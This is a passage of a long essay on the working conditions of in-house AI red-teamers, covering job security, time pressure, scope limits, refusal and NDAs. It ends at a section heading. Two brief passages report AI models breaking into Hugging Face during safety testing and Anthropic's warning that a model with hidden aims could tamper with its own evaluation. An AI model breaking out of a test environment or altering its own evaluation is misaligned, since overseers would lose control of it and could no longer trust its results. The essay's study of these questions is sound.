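# Employment conditions of in-house AI red-teamers: job security, power to refuse, and non-disclosure agreements

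## Who tests a company's models from the inside, and on what terms

In-house AI red-teamers are employees who attack their own company's AI models to find failures before customers or criminals do. Most large AI developers employ some. They learn in detail what is wrong with a product, often before its release, while their employer sets their tasks, receives their reports and pays their wages. Researchers have studied the techniques of the job more than its terms of employment. The research on those terms is recent, and much of it is about content moderators, contract testers or AI safety staff in general rather than in-house red-teamers.

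### What red-teaming is

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues complained in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that such loose wording leaves practical questions open, such as who takes part, which risks they look for and who reads the results.

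Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, in which engineers run a model through a fixed set of questions and compare scores. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find harms nobody has yet listed. The results therefore depend heavily on what the tester thinks of trying and what the employer lets them try.

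Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on or with Microsoft's AI Red Team, describe a test of whether an image generator would fall back on gender stereotypes. They wrote prompts about people at work without giving anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times, because a generative model can answer the same request differently each time, and then labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. The tester played an average user, and the work involved no hacking and nothing dangerous.

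The team writes up such a case under fixed headings: the system, the kind of user the tester imitated, the techniques, the steps in order, the weakness and the impact. Here the weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was pictures that could reinforce stereotypes about men and women. No heading covers whether the product should ship. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Other companies write their reports differently or don't share them. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for disclosure. The organisers of only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour.

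*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. Feffer and colleagues date the term itself to the US military of the 1960s, whose red teams played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to train officers to challenge their own side's plans.

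Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies adopted only part of this tradition. A military red team could ask whether a plan made sense at all, whereas an AI red team mostly looks for flaws in a finished model. An employee on such a team can report that the model failed a test, but only long after someone else decided to build it.

### Four groups of testers

Companies draw their testers from four groups, and a good deal of what people write about "red-teamers" is true of only one of them.

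| Group | Employer | Pay | Access to the model | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red-teamers | The developer | Salary, often with equity | Often before release; some can inspect the model's inner workings | Employment contract |
| Outsourced red-teamers | A vendor, or no fixed employer | Wages, or payment by the task | Usually a remote connection, for a limited time | Job with the vendor, or piecework |
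| Invited outside experts | A university, another firm or themselves | Sometimes money, often credits or prestige | Usually a remote connection; sometimes a version without safeguards | Agreement for a particular project |
| Volunteers | None for this work | None | Whatever the organisers can negotiate | Rules of the event |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, early on outsourced testing to several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online, and told them to make its chatbot misbehave. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, use the case to show how red-teaming moves from employees to vendors, often overseas, whose workers have weaker protections, less secure jobs and few career prospects. Feffer and colleagues noticed that crowd testers worked under time pressure and tended to look for risks that were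 easy to expose, so harder ones could go untested.

Invited experts have more time and know more about particular dangers. OpenAI brought in more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online products. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies reward these experts with prestige, free use of the model or a chance of a job instead of cash. Microsoft's later *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, by contrast, announces unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, and a network of specialists who will join particular tests. It also acknowledges that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations.

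Volunteers mostly test models at public events. More than 2,000 of them attacked large language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, where the organisers accommodated novices and children. Volunteers can leave if they dislike a task, but the companies decide whether to grant them access and whether to act on what they find.

In practice the groups mix, and an in-house tester may direct the others. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, for example, guides internal and external tests of biological risk and helps run the programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws.

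### Where in-house testers sit

Job titles don't reliably show who counts as an in-house tester. Some companies have a dedicated red team. Gillespie and colleagues also describe employee testers in trust and safety divisions, legal and compliance departments, and wider "responsible AI" programmes. They note that smaller-scale red-teaming happens throughout product development, where the tester may be a colleague of the people who built the feature. Other testers come from computer security and keep that field's habits.

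Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded it, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that its mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. He describes members including specialists in neuroscience and bioweapons, military veterans and people who have been in prison.

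Anthropic has at least two such groups, one of them in its trust and safety department, Safeguards. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a job advertisement, offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year for someone to imitate fraudsters and hackers across Anthropic's products. Applicants need a public body of work, such as blog posts or published reports of software flaws. Anthropic is therefore recruiting people who have a habit of publicizing flaws, which employment may well curb. It also sponsors visas for some hires, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose the job.

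The other group, the Frontier Red Team, studies what advanced models could do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous work. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described his team as part of both the policy and the research organisations, but Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* (2026) placed it within policy. Anthropic counts 38 posts on its *Frontier Red Team* page, and the ones it currently features are about cryptography and the security of other people's software. The team is open about its work in ways that are comfortable for the company, but this does not show whether a member could publish an embarrassing fault in Claude against the company's wishes.

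OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* advertises a job on the Intelligence and Investigations team that pays $198,000 to $320,000 plus equity. The specialist assesses how much a model could help a real attacker and whether the safeguards hold, then makes recommendations to the security, research, product, policy and engineering teams. In a legal notice about background checks, OpenAI lists keeping non-public information confidential as one of the job's duties.

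These pay figures are for specialist posts in expensive American cities, so they don't indicate the pay of a product engineer who only occasionally red-teams.

### The claim by Gillespie and colleagues

Gillespie and colleagues write that people who red-team for their own company typically have the job security of full employment, but may be unable to refuse a request to red-team. They may also be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching corporate norms or a legally binding non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

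This picture is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw, Mary Gray and Jina Suh, who wrote the essay, work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a large red team of its own. They write that the essay is not based on any particular empirical study or on internal Microsoft information. They cite nothing for the points about job security and refusal. For the point about NDAs, they cite research on social media companies, chiefly Meta, that drew on public statements and leaked documents. That research was not about red-teamers, and it mentions NDAs only in passing, to explain why outsiders know so little about disputes inside such companies.

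*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) is somewhat closer to the subject, and describes red-teaming as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements". Its co-authors include Siva Kumar of Microsoft and Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming efforts at OpenAI, and both were in a position to know. But the paper is a workshop proposal and contains no data. Shaw, Gray and Suh are also co-authors, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

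Numbers are even scarcer. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI models for a living (*AURA*, 2024). About 78% were full-time employees and 21% full-time contractors. This gives little support to the point about job security, because only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming. To protect respondents, the researchers also did not ask who employed them, so a "full-time employee" could work for a vendor rather than a developer.

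For many people, red-teaming is only part of a job. Five of the nine red-teamers in the survey also labelled data, and four of those five moderated content as well. The nine spent a median of 15 hours a week exposed to the material, whereas most people in the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Nine is a tiny group, but these findings fit the description of testers scattered across departments.

The essay is best read as an informed hypothesis. Its point about job security is most convincing as a comparison, since a salaried employee is surely more secure than a crowdworker on piece rates, but it overstates how secure American jobs are.

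### The basic employment terms

Most US employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and they may leave just as freely. Full-time status brings a salary and benefits but does not guarantee that the job will last.

Pay in the form of vested equity can tie a tester to the company even after they leave. Vested equity is company shares, or similar rights, that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. If the shares do not trade on a stock exchange, the holder may need the company's cooperation to sell them.

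An NDA is a contract that forbids a person from revealing specified information. A red-teamer's NDA can cover most of what the job produces, including the wording of attacks, the model's replies and the reports, and it can still apply after the job ends.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. A former red-teamer bound by one could keep every technical detail private and still break the promise by calling the company's testing careless.

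## How company pressure shapes what is tested

Managers can influence a red-team test without editing the report, because they decide when the test starts, what it covers, how many people and how much computing power it gets, and when it stops. Testers can carry out their instructions well and still miss a serious fault because nobody asked them to look for it or because time ran out.

### The interviews in China

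The most detailed evidence on these decisions comes from China. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes interviews with 17 people who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, WeChat and other networks, then asked the first participants to suggest others. They used two pilot interviews to refine the questions. The other 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily routines, tools, dealings with other departments and the strain of handling harmful material. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts without starting from a fixed theory, then sorted 266 labels into 31 categories.

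Only six of the 15 participants worked inside technology companies: three red-teamers, two engineers who red-teamed alongside their main jobs, and a product manager responsible for the risks of an educational product. Five were university researchers, two worked for firms that test other companies' models, and two tested AI for government projects. Almost all the participants were in their twenties, and more than half had red-teamed for less than a year.

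Ren and colleagues name three ways organisations weaken a test. "Resistance" occurs when a company balks at a finding because acting on it would mean expensive changes. "Inertia" occurs when testers find little because habit, or closeness to the developers, narrows what they try. "Mediocracy" is their word for addressing only the worst harms that testers find, to avoid trouble with regulators.

A sample of fifteen people, some of whom recommended one another, can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Many of them tested applications for shopping, social media or therapy rather than the most advanced models, so their experience is weak evidence about conditions at OpenAI or Anthropic. Their accounts are more useful where workers in other countries describe the same thing.

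### The start date

Eleven participants in Ren and colleagues' study described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then the company has spent its money and announced its plans, and a finding about the basic design can force it to redo months of work. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the resistance they heard about to this timing.

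One in-house participant, an engineer who also red-teamed, tested an app that lets customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. The early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store, and she felt a lot of pressure. People at the company joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Some of her tests measured how the app performed under heavy traffic and on weak connections, which is closer to ordinary quality control than to red-teaming, but a product director would probably resent a delay caused by either kind of test.

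An earlier study of different workers, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), found much the same timing. It drew on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the study did not single out red-teamers. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model but before releasing it, which led to a rush to correct it. One former employee recalled that her colleagues weren't hostile but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Senior managers had set the launch dates with investors' expectations in mind.

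Interviewees who joined a project while it was still an idea had better experiences, because their suggestions could change its direction. Several wanted managers to make early reviews compulsory. A few worked at companies that already required an assessment at the start and sent sensitive projects to a committee, and they mostly liked the system.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of NDAs or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore be missing those under the tightest restrictions, while people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Even so, ethics staff in one study and red-teamers in the other both described being brought in when the product was nearly finished. The most likely explanation is the product schedule, rather than anything specific to China.

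Members of the public see systems even later. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It found that such events let people evaluate finished systems but not shape those still in development. An in-house tester could in principle start much sooner, since the employer has the unfinished model.

Some companies start red-teaming while a model is still being trained. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's test results and known risks, describes tests on several versions during training, including versions without safeguards. These tests concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they don't show that every kind of red-teaming at the company starts this early.

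For highly capable models, even a thorough test just before release may come too late. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during safety testing in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the outside evaluator Apollo Research, argued that a dangerous model can now do damage during training or internal tests, before its public release.

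### The scope of the test and the harms that count

The instructions testers receive limit what a test can find. One in-house red-teamer in China checked an AI system that wrote comments under social media posts. His group of four received a list of sensitive keywords and divided it among themselves to monitor. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the assigned words and had no broader goal.

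An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand forbidden terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts and checked the replies for those terms. This method finds forbidden terms efficiently, but it would miss, for instance, dangerous medical advice given in polite, legal language.

Government keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation and don't carry over directly to American companies, but the broader habit of testing only what someone has already defined does carry over. When Ali and colleagues' interviewees introduced engineers to fairness tools, the engineers wanted to know whether a score of 80% or 85% was good enough. The ethics staff often had no answer, because neither the law nor the research had settled on one. Even an arbitrary target is attractive to engineers because it lets them finish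 the task.

Company targets can also mean that harm needs more proof than benefit. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that made money from user engagement. His team had to show that leaving the product alone would cost more than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there, and the company's data systems made it hard to gather. Meanwhile, managers already collected figures that supported increasing engagement.

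A red-teamer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, "but we'll aim to be the second ...". She reasoned that violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Her account is direct evidence of how one in-house tester understood her company's priorities, but it does not show that the company had adopted them as a policy. Ren and colleagues rely heavily on this one remark for their idea of mediocracy.

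Another company did more than compliance required. An engineer who tested an AI therapy product told the researchers that his team contacted test users who showed signs of distress, offered to meet them, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team felt it owed this to people who were helping with the test.

Testers can also narrow the scope of testing themselves. One participant warned that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for the faults that the training suggests, and so become less creative. Ren and colleagues present this as a danger of being an internal employee, but the participant was a university researcher. In-house testers do have the closeness to development that he worried about. Two of them said their jobs included suggesting repairs as well as attacking the system. Repairs are traditionally the work of the blue team, which builds and maintains the defences.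 Suggesting them may make testers' reports more useful, but it also gives testers a stake in the defences they are supposed to break.

Managers sometimes demand novel attacks instead. The expert on the government chatbot recalled a manager who told the testers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. This was an assumption that the testers could easily have checked by trying those attacks.

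### People, money and computing power

Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small and blue teams as usually larger and better resourced, but their figures only partly support this. Their participant table lists red teams of four to 50 people but omits the size of the blue teams. The one direct comparison comes from an outsourced tester, who described a government project with six junior red-teamers and 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team, at a government research institute, consisted of four part-time interns.

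The red team's seniority may matter more here than its size. A junior tester has to tell experienced engineers that their work is faulty, and may need their help to prove it. The outsourced tester said that being outnumbered put the red team under social pressure it could not really avoid. His team made up for its size by using ChatGPT to rewrite individual pieces of misinformation into many versions, which gave it enough material to attack on a large scale, and it eventually took the lead in the exercises.

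Frequent reorganisations also weaken a small team. The former intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff depended on personal contacts to get anything done, and lost those contacts when managers reshuffled teams.

Testing also competes with product development for chips and money. The e-commerce red-teamer, an outsider to both Microsoft and Baidu, thought that leaders like them were in a position to take security seriously, while companies trying to catch up concentrated on avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. The head of one outside testing company told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require information about unpublished software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Outside testers also complained that they shared one connection to a model and quickly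 hit its usage limits. In-house teams can avoid sharing a connection, but their companies still have to pay for the computing.

### The shrinking test period

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations. The report does not separate the experience of in-house testers from that of outsiders. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved.

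The newspaper compared six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, which OpenAI released that April. Its sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had promised to give models extra training to see how far someone could misuse them, for example to develop a biological weapon, but had done this only with older and weaker models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing an intermediate version of a model and then releasing a later one. OpenAI replied that the two versions were nearly identical.

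Describing the change in testing time as a drop from six months to a few days probably oversimplifies it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and outside evaluators have published. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but did not disclose how long each had with the model. The independent evaluator METR spent at least 15 days testing o3 and a smaller related model. Some of the other periods were much shorter.

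| Model | Launch | Outside evaluator | Published test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
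| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

miclchen used an AI model to compile the list and spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. Taken together, they suggest that test periods were already short in 2024 and have gone up and down since. They apply to outsiders only. An in-house team can begin before the developer is ready to share a model with anyone else, and may have much longer.

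Outside evaluators can also decline to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research did so after it received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and decided that the experiments it needed would take too long. An employee who reached the same conclusion would have to raise it with a manager, who may already have promised a launch date.

Anthropic provides rare first-hand evidence of pressure on an in-house team. In the same system card, it writes that staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with hidden aims could use such work to tamper with its own evaluation. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it had found no sign of such aims. But it warned that if development schedules stay compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully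 understand". The passage concerns evaluation in general, not just red-teaming. The admission deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to giving both in-house and outside evaluation teams adequate time, computing power, staff and engineering support. The code's example of adequate time is at least 20 business days for most of the serious risks it covers. None of the working periods in the table reaches 20 business days, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch.

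### Who gets the disturbing work

Managers also decide which testers handle the worst material. The e-commerce red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that the people who checked AI-generated pornography at her company were mostly men at first. Men who were uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left. A senior colleague who had resigned told her that the images had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could damage men's health.

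Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them the work on pornographic material. By the time of the interview, women did all of it, and any woman who joined as a red-teamer was assigned to that group. The red-teamer interviewed had noticed that meetings felt slightly uncomfortable when a man presented the material but much more normal when a woman did, a habit that can make an unequal division of work look natural.

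She was an in-house employee describing her own workplace, so this is direct evidence, but it comes mainly from one person. Ren and colleagues make the broader claim that students, recent graduates and women frequently do the red-teaming. Their sample was young, but she was one of only two women among its 17 members. Her account supports the narrower claim that one company steered women towards one kind of harmful material.

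The men's discomfort did not reduce the amount of disturbing work, which passed to colleagues whom managers expected to put up with it. Most companies in the study did not offer formal psychological support, and one outsourced tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health.

### Pressure to lose and orders to stop

The most direct pressure in the Chinese interviews came at the end of a test. One outsourced tester recalled that his boss hinted at the start that the red team should not be too harsh on the blue team, and by the fifth day was hinting that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

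The other outsourced tester had worked on weather prediction software. His team made the system report invented disasters, with some entertaining details, and the leaders thought these reports might attract users on social media. Then the testers got into the underlying system and found that they could pause the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the weakness. The leaders, who the tester said "want the blue team to win," were furious and ordered his team to stop.

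Halting the attack would have been reasonable if real forecasts depended on those sensors, but it is unclear from the published account whether they did. But he also said several leaders had hinted that the team's whole approach was unsustainable, which suggests that they objected to more than that one risky experiment.

Both men worked for firms that tested other organisations' products, and Ren and colleagues identify the furious leaders in the weather case as clients. A testing firm that embarrasses a client may lose the next contract. An in-house team doesn't run that risk, though its manager may have to face the product director every week. None of the in-house participants quoted in the paper describes a hint to lose or an order to stop. The two stories show that such pressure exists in the trade, but not that it is common inside AI developers.

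Outside evaluators of the most advanced models also depend on developers, though less than in-house red-teamers do. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". He thought the short test periods and limited access resulted from this.

Pressure on ethics staff in technology companies was usually less explicit. Nobody had to order them to stop, because they could foresee how objecting might harm them. One told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president would back a team that obstructed someone's launch. Another left his employer because he expected to have to tell product teams to cancel a release, with no protection if they reacted badly.

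### The managers' case

A generative model accepts an almost unlimited range of requests, so red-teamers could test it forever. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and a manager who does so is not necessarily hiding anything. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. His point about team size was reasonable, but he also insisted that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in its algorithms.

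OpenAI defended itself in 2025 by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software can repeat thousands of known attacks faster than people can, but it is less clear that it can replace a tester who thinks of a new one. Of the 15 people in the Chinese interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Tools have improved since, so that finding may be out of date.

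A company facing competition has not necessarily rushed a particular release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, shortly after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". An executive told Fortune (2025) that the declaration had helped but did not explain the timing. The company had worked on the model for many months, and selected customers had tried it for several weeks. These customers, including a legal software firm and the note-taking company Notion, were helping to test the model's performance, so we can infer little from their access about how long the red team had.

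Shorter testing is sometimes appropriate. The European code allows lighter treatment of a model that scores no higher than an earlier, safe model and poses no materially different danger. This is a sensible way to save effort on minor updates, but a new flagship model that its developer advertises as more capable will seldom qualify.

Some findings are expensive to fix, and some have no known fix. Product teams may also fear that a fix will make the model worse, though one trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that this had not happened with his suggestions. Managers can delay the product, drop the feature or accept the risk, and a company may have defensible reasons to accept it. But whoever decides must know what the risk is, and they won't if red-teamers follow a hint to let the blue team win or leave the awkward question out of a test.

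## Whether an in-house tester can refuse a task

An in-house red-teamer may refuse work because it is harming them, because they think it wrong or unlawful, or because they don't want their name on the result. Gillespie and colleagues suggested that employees may be unable to refuse, but did not separate these grounds. A manager can often give a disturbing task to somebody else, but having somebody else sign a doubtful report does not fix the report.

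No published study appears to have examined how often in-house red-teamers refuse tasks, or what happens when they do. The closest evidence comes from small studies of people who handle harmful content, and from software engineers in other jobs.

### Declining work that harms the tester

A distressed tester can make a limited request, such as to skip one category of content, stop for the day or move to another project. The manager can agree, offer help that makes the task easier to bear, or insist that the task is part of the job.

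In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries a particular risk because the tester helps to create the harmful material, whereas a content moderator looks at posts that other people wrote. A red-teamer may read white supremacist blogs, work out how their readers would talk to a chatbot, write those messages, get a racist reply and document how it was done, then start again with another harm. Pendse and colleagues call this work "interactional labor".

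They are mainly concerned about moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their moral code. Testers may also worry that being good at inventing cruel prompts reflects badly on their character.

Most of the support for this argument comes from other settings. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. The most relevant experiment repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality, with participants giving electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker but still measurable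 when she communicated only by text, which is the condition closest to typing at a chatbot. The effect on red-teamers may therefore be real but smaller. It is also hard to predict the effects of years in a job from a laboratory session.

Evidence from red-teamers is much thinner. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and relied mainly on a newspaper essay by two people who had red-teamed and on a study by Zhang and colleagues. That study surveyed nine red-teamers and interviewed seven. The interviews suggested that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. But nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the survey, which also covered moderators and data labellers. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to use the support offered. Another, who tested only occasionally, was happy with a walk or a game of Tetris after seeing a disturbing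 image. Anthropic's early crowdworkers mostly felt positive about their tasks.

Some in-house staff describe the work as hard. In a 2024 talk at DEF CON, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to be kind to red teams because they deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. The work plausibly harms some testers, especially those who do it all week, but nobody knows how many.

Pendse and colleagues borrow their remedies from four professions.

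| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a cruel or disturbed person | Treat the attacker as a separate character, use a different account for testing, and discuss afterwards how the role felt |
| Mental health professionals | Facing harm that never runs out | Vary the assignments, and see the work as part of a wider effort |
| Conflict photographers | Recording distressing scenes in detail | Set personal limits, learn one's own warning signs, and have someone on staff who knows the work and can spot distress |
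| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material over and over | Shrink images, mute sound, pay experienced peers to give support, and tell testers what their findings changed |

These proposals are made by analogy, and Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of them on red-teamers. The most useful evidence is about moderators. Those who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not significantly better off. That doesn't show that counselling is useless, because people may seek professional help when they already feel worse.

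Almost all of these remedies help a tester keep doing the work. Varying the assignments comes closest to letting a tester refuse a task, but the manager still chooses them.

One red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study recommended asking new staff what they could tolerate and offering them alternative assignments. Another divided the work according to the team's strengths and liked using ready-made lists of prompts because it was then possible to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Gillespie and colleagues also mention opt-outs and a choice of topics as possible protections, but give no example of an employee using either.

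Research describes opt-outs for crowdworkers in more detail. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who set tasks for them and three platform representatives. One worker had accepted a task, found part of it very stressful and felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several wanted to be able to stop and still receive partial pay. The people setting the tasks worried that too few workers would be left if everyone could filter out sensitive material. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 task designers, describes a field without standard procedures for warning workers about what they will see.

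A salaried tester who skips a task keeps the day's pay but risks their reputation, since a manager may conclude that they are unsuited to the team. Even asking for help can feel risky. Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators did not confide in company counsellors because they feared their employer would hear about it.

### Declining work the tester thinks wrong

Counselling and shorter hours don't address an objection to the purpose of a task. The best evidence on what workers do about such objections comes from Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*. They ran a survey for 87 days in the summer of 2022, asking whether people had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. Respondents averaged 17 years of coding experience, and 90 had full-time jobs.

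People volunteered for the survey because they had something to report, so it can't measure how common any reaction is. The study was not about red-teamers, and only one interviewee was working for a very large technology company at the time. Respondents most often worried about military use (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

Some engineers changed the task rather than refuse it. For example, a machine-learning researcher feared that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it, and steered them towards the easier job of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. This worked because the ethical option also took less work.

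A handful of respondents asked for a different project. One of them wrote, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Another respondent's company had a policy that anyone could decline to work on software projects involving military use. This is the clearest opt-out rule in any of these studies, but the only evidence for it is one survey answer about an unnamed firm. The studies of red-teamers describe nothing comparable at an AI developer.

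Others gave their managers an ultimatum, with mixed results. An engineer on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another engineer objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The client didn't care, the manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

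Several respondents refused in secret. One deliberately did a poor job on a system for getting around spam filters, and another only pretended to complete the task. Secret refusal would be especially dangerous in red-teaming, because a half-hearted attack on a model usually finds no problems, and managers may take that as evidence that the model is safe. A company that punishes open refusal may therefore get worse tests without knowing it.

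Engineers' freedom to refuse depended a good deal on money. Respondents mentioned families and high prices as reasons to keep quiet, and savings or a lack of debt as reasons they could act. One interviewee no longer needed the pay after inheriting their father's life insurance money. Immigration status also mattered. One interviewee said that Indian workers on employer-sponsored H-1B visas have very little time to find another job and end up taking whatever is available.

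Seniority made it easier to ask for a move, particularly at firms with many projects. Even a strong contract offered limited protection. One aid-sector engineer said his director admitted that the engineer couldn't be fired, then told him that his career in the field was pretty much over.

The psychological harm could also be severe. One interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after a failed attempt to raise a concern, and another vomited in the car park before work.

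A specialist red-teamer at a large American developer probably earns more than many of these engineers and can build savings. But some depend on sponsored visas, and because few companies build the most advanced models, a reputation for refusing work could be hard to escape.

### Declining to sign the result

A tester may agree to run a test but object to the conclusion the company draws from it. They can ask for their name to be removed from the report, add a written dissent, or refuse to confirm that the testing was adequate. The manager can change the wording, record the disagreement, or find someone else to sign. If the report is issued in the team's name, the tester may have no individual signature to withhold.

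This is the least studied kind of refusal. In the best-known dispute over names at an AI company, which was not about red-teaming, it was the company that wanted names removed. In 2020 Google wanted Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so, and soon lost her job. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and the company said that she had resigned. The case shows that a company may care a great deal about whose names are on a piece of research.

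Refusing to sign delays the company very little, so a manager can easily allow it. The tester loses credit for the work, which can hurt their job prospects in a field where some employers ask applicants for a public record of their findings. Refusing may also achieve very little. If the objection stays in an email to one manager, executives can approve the release without learning that their own expert would not defend the test.

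### What the law protects

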